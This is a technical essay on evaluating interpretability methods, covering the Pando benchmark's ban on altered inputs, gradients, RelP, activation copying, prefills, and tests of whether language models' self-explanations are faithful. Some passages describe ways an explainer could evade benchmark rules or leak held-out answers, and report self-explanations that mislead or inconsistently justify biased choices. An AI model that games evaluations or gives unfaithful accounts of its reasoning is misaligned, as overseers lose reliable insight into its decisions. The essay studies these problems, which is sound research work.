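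Training on incomplete text also changed the explanations. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text, the researchers used a random search to find the words whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Removing those words lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary models and by 31.6 points in models trained on incomplete text. Part of the larger drop was probably a reaction to the damaged text. How much is unclear from this comparison, because the extra training may also have taught the models to rely on different words.

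Without this training, the method of removal matters. The researchers tested five methods on two kinds of language model. Using a placeholder or making the model ignore the removed words usually preserved accuracy best. Accuracy was often more than 10 points lower when the gaps were filled with words predicted by another language model. This is surprising because the filled-in text should look more natural. It possibly happens because a plausible new word can change the meaning, so that the original label no longer applies. A realistic alteration can therefore be a worse test of what happens when information is missing.

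Training on incomplete text helps a developer who plans to explain a model later, but not an auditor with a finished model, because the retrained version may not behave like the one in use. Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that their training removes all influence of the random starting point.

### Judging explanations by real records

Some later work also excludes unrealistic inputs when evaluating explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) considers Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions but may reach them differently. The paper's principle of "on-manifold evaluation" is that a change in a model's behaviour outside the manifold, the region of possible inputs where real data lie, should not affect how we judge explanations of that model.

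AXE tests whether the fields that an explanation ranks as most important can predict the model's answers, without ever running the model on a made-up input. For each record, it takes the n most important fields according to the explanation and finds the k other records most similar on those fields alone. It then predicts the model's answer for the record from the model's answers for these neighbours. An explanation gets a high score if such predictions are usually right.

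Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with two scores that rely on altering inputs. They used ten set-ups with models built to answer differently on synthetic inputs. Each model relied on one protected field, such as race or gender. AXE always scored the explanation that named this field above those that named a decoy. In a test with credit data, for example, it gave the true explanation 1.00 and the decoy 0.68. One of the other scores failed in three set-ups and the other in seven.

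This was a favourable test for AXE, because a single field determined nearly all of each model's answers on real records. Like cohort Shapley, AXE can give credit to fields the model doesn't use. If two fields are always equal and the model uses only one, an explanation naming either one gets the same score.

According to the paper, explanations should also reveal differences between models that make similar predictions by different means. AXE can't do this when two models make the same predictions on all real records, because it gives any explanation the same score for both, even if the models use different fields. Altered inputs could distinguish the models, but on-manifold evaluation excludes that evidence.

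### Bare and realistic settings for language models

Large language models are trained on such varied text that it is hard to say which inputs are off-distribution. It is more practical to ask whether a test resembles the way people use the model. An investigator can change a name in a natural way and still get misleading results because the rest of the prompt is too simple.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with up to 120 real résumés for jobs in information technology. They changed the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. The bare version of the prompt gave no details about the employer, while the realistic version added Meta's name, job locations and a description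 of its culture from its careers page. Both versions used real résumés, so the test varied the realism of the surrounding prompt rather than that of the résumé.

The table averages the results over the four instructions. The gap is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap, bare | Gap, with company details | Interviewed, bare | Interviewed, with company details |
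|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |

Race appeared to make little difference in the bare test, but with company details, every model favoured Black candidates. The models also tended to favour women, usually by a smaller margin. Meta's description included language about diversity, but removing that language from the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o left gaps of similar size.

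The last two columns suggest that the difference may arise partly because a name can change only close decisions, and a model that accepts nearly everyone may have few of them. Another experiment is consistent with this. Karvonen and Marks had three commercial models write brief reasoning before answering and found no measurable racial gap with company details alone. The gap returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% or so of candidates.

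Acceptance rates probably don't fully explain the difference in gaps, though. With one of the four instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 82% of candidates in the realistic version and had a gap of 7.5 points. With another, it also accepted 82% in the bare version, but the gap was 1.4 points.

Changing the context doesn't always change the result. In an experiment described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, researchers changed names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts and had 11 models rate them. Women and racial minorities received slightly higher ratings than white men, often by just a few percentage points. The result held when the researchers changed the description of the school district from diverse to predominantly white. Their test replaced one context with another, whereas Karvonen and Marks added context to a prompt that had very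 little.

Making the alteration more realistic can make the result harder to interpret. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership of the alumni network of one of four colleges, two historically Black and two predominantly white. Mistral favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. An employer might see résumés like these after anonymising applications, but a college can suggest prestige or region as well as race. As evidence that race was involved, Karvonen and Marks report that the gap shrank when they suppressed a representation of race inside the model, which they had identified from other data.

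The study of unmentioned factors in loan and hiring decisions altered complete applications, which are more realistic inputs than one-line templates. But the results from Karvonen and Marks suggest that the size of the effects it found could still change with the instructions around the application.

### Which questions need realistic alterations

If changing a field reliably changes a model's answer, that proves the model can respond to the field, even if the input is unrealistic. Unrealistic inputs can also reveal errors that might matter later, because the inputs a model receives in use can change. The issue hardly arises for the car models in *Pando*, because an altered car is about as ordinary as the original.

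Realistic inputs are needed to measure how much a field matters in use, such as how many decisions would change if applicants had a different race. An average over unrealistic inputs can mostly reflect extreme answers that no real case would receive, as with the Boston house prices. Evidence that a field has little or no effect also has to come from realistic conditions. The bare hiring test correctly found small gaps in a setting few employers would use, but it would have been wrong to assume the gaps stayed small elsewhere.

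Explaining one real decision often requires testing both realistic and unrealistic inputs. The investigator can start from the real record and try values that occur in similar records. Any change in the answer then applies to inputs the model could plausibly receive. If only an impossible combination changes the answer, the result shows something about the model's rule but may have no bearing on any real case.

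Sometimes no realistic alteration can show which input a model uses. In the earlier car dealer example, only a car unlike any on file can show whether the model uses mpg or horsepower. The difference doesn't matter for the cars now on file, but it would once the dealer stocked a powerful car with high mpg.

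## Which operations count as modifying an input

Changing the Toyota's fuel economy from 29 to 59 mpg modifies the input. Other operations are harder to classify because a language model computes with numbers derived from the text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The network's layers then turn these embeddings into further numbers called activations. An investigator with white-box access can change any of these numbers, or calculate what would happen if they changed, without changing the text.

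*Pando* bans new or modified inputs but doesn't define modification in general. Zhong and colleagues applied the ban when their research agent proposed changing field values. For other operations, the best guide is what they allowed in practice.

### Gradients as estimates of an alteration

With a gradient, an investigator can estimate the effect of a small alteration:

change in f ≈ gradient × change in the input

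If a model's preference for yes falls by 0.5 for each extra mile per gallon, a rise of 2 mpg should lower it by about 1.

Zhong and colleagues measure this preference as Δ(x), the model's logit for yes minus its logit for no. A logit is a raw score that the model converts into a probability. They take the gradient with respect to the embedding eₜ of each token t. If a different token has the embedding e′ₜ, the formula becomes

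Δ(altered input) − Δ(x) ≈ (e′ₜ − eₜ) · ∂Δ/∂eₜ

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the gradient is (−3, 4), and the new token would change the embedding by (0.1, −0.2). The estimated change in preference is (−3 × 0.1) + (4 × −0.2) = −1.1. The investigator gets this estimate without running the model on the altered input.

The scores in *Pando* don't depend on any particular new token. Zhong and colleagues take the length of the gradient, which is √(9 + 16) = 5 in this example, and add the lengths for all tokens in a field. A length of 5 means moving the embedding by 0.1 in the most effective direction changes the preference by about 0.5. The score doesn't indicate whether a higher value of the field makes a yes more or less likely.

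Calculating a gradient takes a forward pass, which is an ordinary run of the model, and a backward pass, which works back from the output to the input. Both use the original text. The investigator could get nearly the same information by adding a tiny amount to the embedding, running the model again and comparing the outputs, but the second run would use something other than the given input. If the investigator kept increasing the amount until the embedding of "29" became that of "59", the result would be the model's answer for the altered car. No natural break separates a gradient from a forbidden query, so a rule has to specify which operations it allows. *Pando* permits gradients, since they are among the methods it tests.

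### Where the estimate fails

The formula is reliable only for small changes. Suppose that f is 1 for cars with at most 32 mpg and 0 for all others. It is flat on both sides of the threshold, so its gradient at 29 mpg is zero. The formula therefore predicts that changing the fuel economy will have no effect, but raising it to 59 mpg changes f from 1 to 0.

A trained network usually has a steep slope instead of a sudden jump. Suppose the preference for yes is 10 · tanh(32.5 − m), where m is the fuel economy in mpg and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The preference is close to 10 when m is very low and close to −10 when it is very high.

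| Change in mpg | Estimated change in preference | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 30 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| 29 to 59 | −1.1 | −20.0 |
| 32 to 33 | −7.9 | −9.2 |
| 32 to 59 | −212 | −14.6 |

The estimate is much too small far from the threshold. Near the threshold, it is accurate for small changes but much too large for big ones. A high score therefore shows that the output is sensitive to the field near this input, but a low score is weak evidence that the model ignores the field.

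### How RelP works

Activation patching tests what part of a network does by copying its activations from one run into another. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) develops a fast approximation called relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a quantity that often gives a better estimate.

For example, a good model completes "After Ben and Anna went to the park, Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". Swapping the two names throughout changes the answer to "Ben". The investigator runs the model on both sentences, then reruns it on the original with one component's activation copied from the swapped version. If this greatly reduces the preference for "Anna", the component helps determine the answer. Testing every component this way takes a separate run for each.

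Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It applies the first-order formula to a component's activation a:

effect ≈ (a from the swapped sentence − a from the original) · gradient

RelP keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

effect ≈ (a from the swapped sentence − a from the original) · ρ

The coefficient ρ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the components. Each component's share is a · ρ, and the propagation rules are designed to keep the total the same at every layer. In practice, applying them mostly means treating some quantities as constants during the backward pass.

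Normalisation layers show why this can help. Such a layer subtracts the average of its inputs and divides by their spread. With two inputs a₁ and a₂, the first output is (a₁ − a₂)/(2s), where s is the spread. If the inputs are 3 and −3, then s is 3 and the output is 1. A small change to either input changes the numerator and the spread in proportion, so the output stays at 1 and the gradient is zero. But if the inputs swap places, the output becomes −1. RelP treats s as fixed at 3, so it estimates a change of −12/6 = −2. This estimate is exact because the swap doesn't change the spread, which won't generally be true in a real network.

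Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others, and RelP holds these weights constant too. It also has a rule for gates, which multiply two activations. If the activations are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each activation by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. RelP halves both amounts so that they add up to 6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates from attribution patching and RelP with the effects measured by activation patching, using 100 pairs of sentences in eight language models. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention layers.

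Integrated gradients also deals with flat regions, by averaging the gradient over a series of points between a baseline and the input. In the fuel-economy illustration, the average slope between 29 and 59 mpg, multiplied by 30, gives the correct change of −20. However, the investigator has to run the model at the points in between. In a language model, these can be blends of embeddings that correspond to no text. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the parts of a small model that handle subject–verb agreement, RelP did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps. The methods described in *Pando* don't include integrated gradients, so the paper doesn't settle whether blended embeddings count as modified inputs.

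The original form of RelP also needs a second input, which in these tests was an altered copy of the first. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave situations without a known counterfactual input to future work. Zhong and colleagues don't need one, because they use only the modified backward pass on each given car and add up the resulting scores for each field. A rule can't classify RelP by name, because only one version uses an altered input.

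### What the scores depend on

In *Pando*, gradients and RelP were the only white-box methods that clearly helped predict a model's answers. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues checked what each tool's scores depend on, using 80 car models that had no training in explanation.

Their first measure, R², is the share of the variation in the scores that a given fact explains. Suppose a tool scores brand and colour at 2 each in a model that uses neither, and at 10 each in a model that uses both. Knowing which field a score belongs to doesn't help predict it, because both fields average 6, so R² is 0. Also knowing whether the model uses the field predicts every score exactly, which raises R² to 1. For the five fields with two possible values, Zhong and colleagues calculated R² from the field's identity, then added its value, and finally added whether it was in the rule.

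They also calculated the area under the curve (AUC) for each of the ten fields. For colour, this is the probability that a randomly chosen score from a model that uses colour is higher than a randomly chosen score from one that doesn't. An AUC of 1 means that the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Several of the tools use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's activations into features with short descriptions. A field's score depends on how many active features have descriptions that mention it and how active those features are. The versions in the table select features by strength, by gradient, or by how distinctive they are for the input.

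| Tool | R² from field identity | Added by its value | Added by being in the rule | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 | 0.90 |
| Gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 | 0.85 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder, strongest features | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.51 |
| Autoencoder, distinctive features | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.51 |
| Autoencoder, selected by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

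Whether a field was in the rule explained more than half of the variation in RelP's scores, but at most 2.3% of the variation in scores from the logit lens and the autoencoders. The latter scores therefore provide little information about which fields a model uses. A model has to represent a car's brand to read the description, even if its rule ignores brand. The logit lens was misleading about colour, with an AUC of 0.22, because it tended to give colour a higher score when the model didn't use it.

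Both successful tools estimate what would happen if a field changed. Estimating the effect of a change isn't enough on its own, since the last autoencoder method also uses gradients to do this and did no better than chance. It estimates the effect of changing a feature rather than a field, and the descriptions of its selected features almost never mentioned the car's fields.

The AUC figures somewhat overstate how useful RelP is for studying a single model. They compare scores for the same field across models, but an investigator has to compare different fields within one model. RelP gave price an average score of 7.3 in models that ignored it, while the number of seats averaged only 7.7 in models that used it. Price probably scores this high because it takes up more tokens.

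RelP can also miss a field on particular inputs. For the model that uses only fuel economy (mpg), the research agent's final method, which includes RelP, gave mpg a score of 43.1 for a rejected car with 35 mpg and 29.6 for rejected cars with 55 and 58 mpg. For an accepted car with 30 mpg, the score was only 2.5, lower than the scores for price, horsepower and year, none of which the model uses. The average mpg score for models that ignore mpg is 3.4, so a score of 2.5 doesn't indicate that this model uses the field.

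Distance from the threshold can't explain the difference, because 30 mpg is much closer to it than 58 is. The model's preference may be nearly flat among the cars it accepts and steeper among those it rejects. Averaged over all ten cars, mpg still came first, at 20.7 against 9.8 for horsepower. An investigator who had only accepted cars could have missed mpg's importance, although changing one of them to 59 mpg would almost certainly have flipped the answer.

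### Hiding words and copying activations

An investigator can hide the Toyota's fuel economy by replacing "29" with a placeholder. This creates new text, so the wording of *Pando*'s rule seems to forbid it. The investigator could instead leave the text unchanged and set the attention weights for "29" to zero, so that no other token receives information from it. Both operations test what the model answers without the fuel economy, and both may give it something unlike its training data. It would be odd to forbid only the one that changes the text, but the rule doesn't mention attention weights.

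Copying activations between two given inputs raises a more serious problem, because it can give the investigator the model's prediction for an altered input without writing one. Suppose the ten cars include the Toyota with 29 mpg and the BMW with 59. If the investigator replaces the Toyota's embeddings for "29" with the BMW's for "59", the rest of the network computes exactly what it would for a Toyota with 59 mpg.

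In later layers, the activations for "59" also contain information from earlier words in the BMW's description, such as its brand and year, so copying them produces a mixture that may not match any possible car. At the end of the network, copying the activations that determine the BMW's answer reproduces that answer.

If the rules allow copying at the first layer, an investigator could do the whole hybrid-car search described earlier, because every hybrid takes its values from two given cars. The exact threshold would still be hard to find, since none of the ten cars has an mpg between 31 and 34.

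One could argue that *Pando* should allow copying activations, since only someone with white-box access can do it and the benchmark is meant to measure what that access adds. But someone with black-box access could get the same answer by typing a different number, if the rules allowed it. Crediting the answer to white-box access would be much the same mistake as ignoring the elicitation confounder. This objection doesn't apply to mixtures of activations in later layers that no text could produce.

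*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) counts both observing an ordinary run and forcing an activation to a chosen value as queries to the model. It also notes that if some explanation answers every query perfectly, removing queries can enlarge the set of perfect explanations but never shrink it. For example, copying one embedding could decide between the fuel-economy rule and the drivetrain-and-year rule, so a ban on copying removes a useful test even if it makes the comparison fairer.

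*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases where disabling a component inside a network leaves the answer unchanged because another part compensates. The same problem arises when either of two input fields is enough to produce the answer and only one is changed.

The benchmark's treatment of circuit tracing doesn't resolve the question. In their code repository, Zhong and colleagues list "activation patching" as the tool behind this method, but in their paper they describe it as estimating how features influence each other. They don't mention copying activations from one of the ten cars to another in either place.

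### Writing the start of the answer

A prefill is text that the investigator writes as the start of the model's answer. Zhong and colleagues get self-explanations with the prefills "yes, because" and "no, because". The ten fields stay the same, but the model also processes text that wasn't in the original input. *Pando* allows this. The prefill repeats an answer the investigator already has, so it doesn't reveal a new one.

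It requires extra computation. The repository describes the budget as about ten forward passes, but a language model needs roughly one pass for each token it writes, and each explanation can be up to ten tokens long. The budget must therefore count inputs rather than forward passes.

The research agent's final method also supplied part of the explanation itself. If the top field scored more than 1.5 times as high as the next, the method added the field's name to the prefill. For an accepted car with 25 mpg, price scored 9.0 and year 5.2, so the prefill was "yes, because the price". The model continued with "is $61,135", although its rule does not use price. The method then passed the whole sentence to GPT-5.1 as the model's own reasoning. When the top-scoring field was the right one, as it was for the rejected car with 35 mpg, the same procedure produced "no, because the mpg is 35". In both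 cases, the explanation repeated the tool's guess, so it was not independent evidence for that guess.

The agent also tried and abandoned what Zhong and colleagues call "counterfactual prefills". Zhong and colleagues don't describe the technique further, but the name suggests forcing the model to justify the opposite answer. They stopped the agent from changing field values but record no objection to these experiments.

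A ban on altered inputs has to cover the contents of a prefill as well as the original fields, because otherwise it could be easy to evade. An investigator could leave the Toyota's description intact, write "no" after it, and then add a complete description of the same car with 59 mpg and another request for a recommendation. The model would then be answering a question about an altered car. A shorter prefill might begin "With 59 mpg, the recommendation would be", but the continuation would be the model's prediction about itself, which could differ from its real answer for such a car.

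### Training a tool on more examples

A tool can also contain information from inputs that the investigator never sees. *Pando* uses sparse autoencoders trained on the original Gemma model, not on the versions that Zhong and colleagues trained to follow a rule. Retraining the autoencoders for the car models might make them more useful, but the researchers decided against it, mainly to limit cost and keep the comparison fair. They particularly worried that training on relevant data would in effect leak more input-output pairs.

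To train an autoencoder on a car model, someone has to run the model on many new cars and record its activations. Activations near the end of the network largely determine whether the answer is yes or no, so the autoencoder could learn patterns from thousands of answers even if nobody recorded those answers. An investigator using it would have the same ten cars as everyone else but might benefit from many more. If the investigator then made better predictions, an improvement that came from the extra cars could look like a benefit of reading the model's internals.

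Training a tool on other models carries less risk. For example, researchers could use models with known rules to measure the score RelP gives each field when the model doesn't use that field, then correct for this in a new model. They would learn nothing from this about how the new model answers for particular cars.

### What the rule settles

*Pando* clearly forbids changing field values and choosing extra inputs, and allows gradients, its own version of RelP and simple prefills. The table shows why the wording alone doesn't decide the other cases. A new label is any answer from the tested model beyond the ten given, including an answer to a partly hidden or mixed input.

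| Operation | Runs the model on new text | Directly changes internal values | Yields a new label | Status in *Pando* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a field value | Yes | No | Yes | Forbidden |
| Gradient | No | No | No | Allowed |
| RelP without a second input | No | No, only the backward calculation | No | Allowed |
| Integrated gradients on embeddings | No | Yes | Yes, for the points in between | Open |
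| Replacing a word with a placeholder | Yes | No | Yes | Forbidden by the wording |
| Setting a word's attention weights to zero | No | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Copying activations between given inputs | No | Yes | Usually | Open |
| Prefill with the known answer and "because" | Yes, after the input | No | No | Allowed |
| Prefill that describes an altered car | Yes, after the input | No | Yes, if the model answers for that car | Open |
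| Training a tool on new inputs to the tested model | Yes, during training | No | Possibly, within the tool | Open, but the designers avoided it |

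## Whether the explainer or only the judge may alter inputs

In a test of explanations, the explainer, which may be a person, a program or the model itself, can use altered inputs to find out what the model does, and the judge can use them to check whether the explanation is right. Many established explainers alter inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a family of them that delete, mask or replace words and measure how the model's output changes. Some tests let only the judge use altered inputs. *Pando* bans them for every method it compares, but uses them to decide which fields an explanation should have named.

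### How *Pando* decides which fields matter

Field F1 compares the fields an explanation names with the relevant fields, which someone first has to identify. To test a field, Zhong and colleagues give it a new random value 10,000 times while holding the others fixed. They count it as relevant if the output changes more than 1% of the time.

Suppose the rule recommends cars with at most 32 mpg. Of the 51 permitted values, 23 give a yes and 28 give a no, so a new random mpg changes the answer with probability 2 × (23/51) × (28/51), or about 50%. Changing any other field never changes the answer. In a four-field rule, a field may affect the answer in only one of the eight situations that the other three fields define. If the field splits the cars in that situation evenly between yes and no, resampling it changes the answer in about 6% of cases (1/8 × 1/2), which is still well above 1%.

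The paper says that the "model's output" has to change, which suggests that the researchers ran the trained language models. Its description of the tree vote also mentions an output change of more than 1%, which would make sense for a probability but not for a yes or no. However, the code repository suggests that they did not run the models, because Zhong and colleagues store the scores there under each planted rule and not under each trained model. Resampling ten fields 10,000 times for all 720 models would also take 72 million runs of a language model, whereas evaluating a decision tree takes very little compute.

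The 1% threshold is another reason to think that Zhong and colleagues used the tree. A trained model may depart from its rule on up to 5% of cases. Suppose that price affects the fuel-economy model's answer only for cars that get 32 or 33 mpg, about 4% of cars. If a new price flips half of those answers, price changes the answer 2% of the time and would count as relevant even if it isn't in the tree. But Zhong and colleagues report that their procedure recovers the fields in the planted tree, so the judge most likely altered inputs to the rule rather than to the language model.

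If so, field F1 measures agreement with the rule the researchers intended to plant. An explainer who correctly reported that this model uses both mpg and price would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 67%. An explainer who missed the effect of price would get an F1 of 100%. Held-out accuracy doesn't have this problem, because it compares predictions with the trained model's own answers.

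### Repeating the judge's procedure

A method that could resample fields on the trained model would repeat the scoring procedure and get nearly perfect field F1 wherever the model follows its rule. It wouldn't need 100,000 runs per model, because the hybrid search finds each relevant field in a few queries. Is this cheating, or just the best way to find the fields?

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) raises the same question about text classifiers. Judges often use two measures to score explanations that highlight words. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when the judge removes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the judge keeps only those words, so a lower value is better. Both measures require only the text, the explanation and the model, so an explainer with the same access can search for the set of words that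 scores best. The paper's question is why anyone should use a different explainer when this one is available.

One answer is that the score may be a poor measure of what people want from an explanation. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer, 40% without the highlighted words and 85% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 50 points and sufficiency is 5. The usual combined score subtracts sufficiency from comprehensiveness, which gives 45. The model's confidence in the original text cancels out, leaving 85 − 40, so the combined score depends only on how the model responds to two texts with words removed.

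*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this weakness. It inflates both scores by manipulating the model's confidence, without changing the predictions or the explanations for the original texts. In the example, a model would score 100 if it were certain of its answer with only the highlighted words and certain of the opposite without them, though nobody would have learned anything more about its answers to real texts.

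An explainer that searches for the best score inherits any fault in the judge's alterations. If both replace words with the same strange placeholder, the judge can't detect that the explanation depends on the placeholder. A judge who altered the text differently, or used real records, would be more likely to notice.

Resampling the car fields doesn't have this fault, because the altered cars are as ordinary as the originals. Investigators want to know which fields can change the model's answer, and resampling comes close to measuring that. Repeating the procedure is therefore a good way to predict its result. It breaks the rules of *Pando*, but it gives a true account of which fields matter.

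Resampling would not solve the whole task, though, since it doesn't reveal the thresholds or how the fields combine.

### Keeping the test answers hidden

Querying the held-out inputs themselves, however, is clearly cheating. The judge is testing whether an explanation predicts answers that the explainer hasn't seen. An explainer who ran the model on the 90 held-out cars could list the model's answers without understanding the rule.

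Even the ten revealed cars could distort the result if the judge scored them. A method that correctly predicts about 75% of the other 90 would score about 77.5% overall, because it already has ten of the answers. Zhong and colleagues' program keeps predictions for all 100 cars but leaves out the ten revealed ones when it calculates accuracy.

If explainers could alter inputs, banning queries on the exact held-out cars would not be enough, because an explainer could change each car's price by a dollar and get almost the same 90 answers. A better safeguard is to make the explainer commit to an explanation before seeing the held-out inputs. *Pando* already works in this order: GPT-5.1 writes its rule from the ten revealed cars, and GPT-4.1 then applies it to the rest.

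With that safeguard, altering the revealed cars would leak almost nothing by accident. Even if an explainer ran the model on all 95,587 copies of the Toyota with one field changed, the chance that any of them matched one of 90 random held-out cars would be about one in two million. Leakage is therefore a reason to hide the test inputs but not to forbid altering the revealed ones.

An explanation can also reveal the answer it is supposed to help people predict. LIME, for example, reports an estimate of the model's output along with the importance of each field, so anyone who sees its explanation of a test input can read off the likely answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found three earlier studies that had used the same inputs for explanation and prediction. In their own version of the test, people studied explanations of one set of inputs and made predictions about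 another.

### Predicting the answer to an altered input

Hase and Bansal also ran a test called counterfactual simulation. A person sees an input, the model's answer and an altered copy of the input, and predicts the model's answer to the copy. The person then sees an explanation of the original answer and predicts again. Any improvement should come from the explanation, because nothing else has changed. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed in 2017 that people edit the input themselves until they thought the output would change. Hase and Bansal supplied ready-made edits instead, because that was easier to do on a large scale.

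Thirty-two students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics made more than 2,100 predictions. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The model's answer stayed the same for half of the altered copies, so always guessing "no change" would be right only half the time.

Before seeing explanations, participants judged 63.1% of the altered copies correctly. Explanations that compared the input with typical examples raised this by 9.5 points. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11.3 points across both kinds of test. Only these two of the 20 comparisons were significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them with altered inputs.

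*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to test self-explanations, with language models making the predictions. The study covers 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, tested on 7,000 pairs of questions. In one pair, a model judges whether each of two patients who differ only in age has heart disease. If the answers differ, a good explanation of either one should mention age.

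Five other models predict the answer to the paired question, with and without the explanation. The score, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. An explanation that misleads the predictors has a negative NSG.

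Self-explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Mayne and colleagues also tried explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack.

The paired questions are counterfactuals only in a loose sense, because the researchers mostly paired existing records instead of editing them. They sorted numbers such as age into bands, then matched records that differed in at most two fields. One of the seven datasets, on moral dilemmas, has a different structure, so they prepared it separately. They argue that synthetic edits often produce irrelevant or implausible cases, such as medically inconsistent patients. A judge can therefore test explanations on altered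 circumstances and still use only observed inputs.

This choice causes a problem when fields are correlated in the data, as mpg and horsepower are in the car dealer's files. If a model uses mpg, an explanation that names horsepower would predict the model's answers just as well as the correct explanation would.

Even with a positive average, between about 6% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve.

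In the income data, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the paired records differed in education as when they didn't. Differences in sensitive characteristics (sex, race or age) had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the failures reflect difficulty in describing the reasoning rather than an attempt to conceal bias.

### Inserting words to test a self-explanation

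*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes an older test, which checks only whether an explanation mentions something shown to affect the model's answer. The researchers insert words into an input and run the model again. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted words, the explanation fails. Suppose a model calls "The film moves slowly" positive. Someone inserts "painfully" before "slowly", and the model switches to negative "because the film is slow". The explanation fails because it leaves out "painfully", the word that changed the answer.

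The researchers trained an editing model to find insertions that expose unfaithful explanations, and compared these with random insertions. On a set of common-sense questions, the editor found such an insertion for up to 46.4% of inputs. The highest figure was 59.0% when they counted failures found by either method.

These figures are the share of inputs for which the judge found at least one failure, so they depend on how many insertions the judge tries. They don't measure how often everyday explanations are unfaithful. If each insertion had an independent 3% chance of revealing a failure, one insertion would reveal failures in 3% of inputs and 20 would reveal them in 46%. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 20 random insertions per input, each an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb. Results from tests with different numbers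 or kinds of insertion are hard to compare.

The test also misses many unfaithful explanations. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes the rule as judging an explanation unfaithful only if the answer changes. Suppose a *Pando* model uses only mpg, but the researchers trained it to cite price. If the judge inserts "shiny" before the car's colour and the answer stays at yes, the model passes, although its explanation is completely wrong. A model whose answers never changed would always pass, however poor its explanations were.

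The test misses any influence that doesn't change the answer, such as an inserted word that lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 55%. When the answer does change, the test checks only whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. An explanation that repeated the whole input would always pass, and so would one that mentioned the inserted word among several false reasons.

Counterfactual simulation also uses cases where the answer stays the same. If a model falsely cites price as its reason, someone who believed it would wrongly expect a different answer when only the price changed, and that error would count against the explanation. Both approaches let the judge alter the inputs but require the explainer to answer without running any tests.

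### Models that write their own altered inputs

In some recent studies, a language model explains its answer by writing an altered input that it predicts will change its answer. The judge then runs the model on that input to check whether the answer changes.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a film review, or judged how one sentence relates to another, and then tried to change its own answer by editing the text as little as possible. Larger models succeeded much more often. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the success rate.

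This may be weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears. A model that can turn a positive review into a clearly negative one, and can recognise a negative review, will usually change its answer. Both are general language skills, and a stronger model is likely to be better at them. A success rate alone doesn't account for these skills, but Mayne and colleagues' comparison with explanations from other models does.

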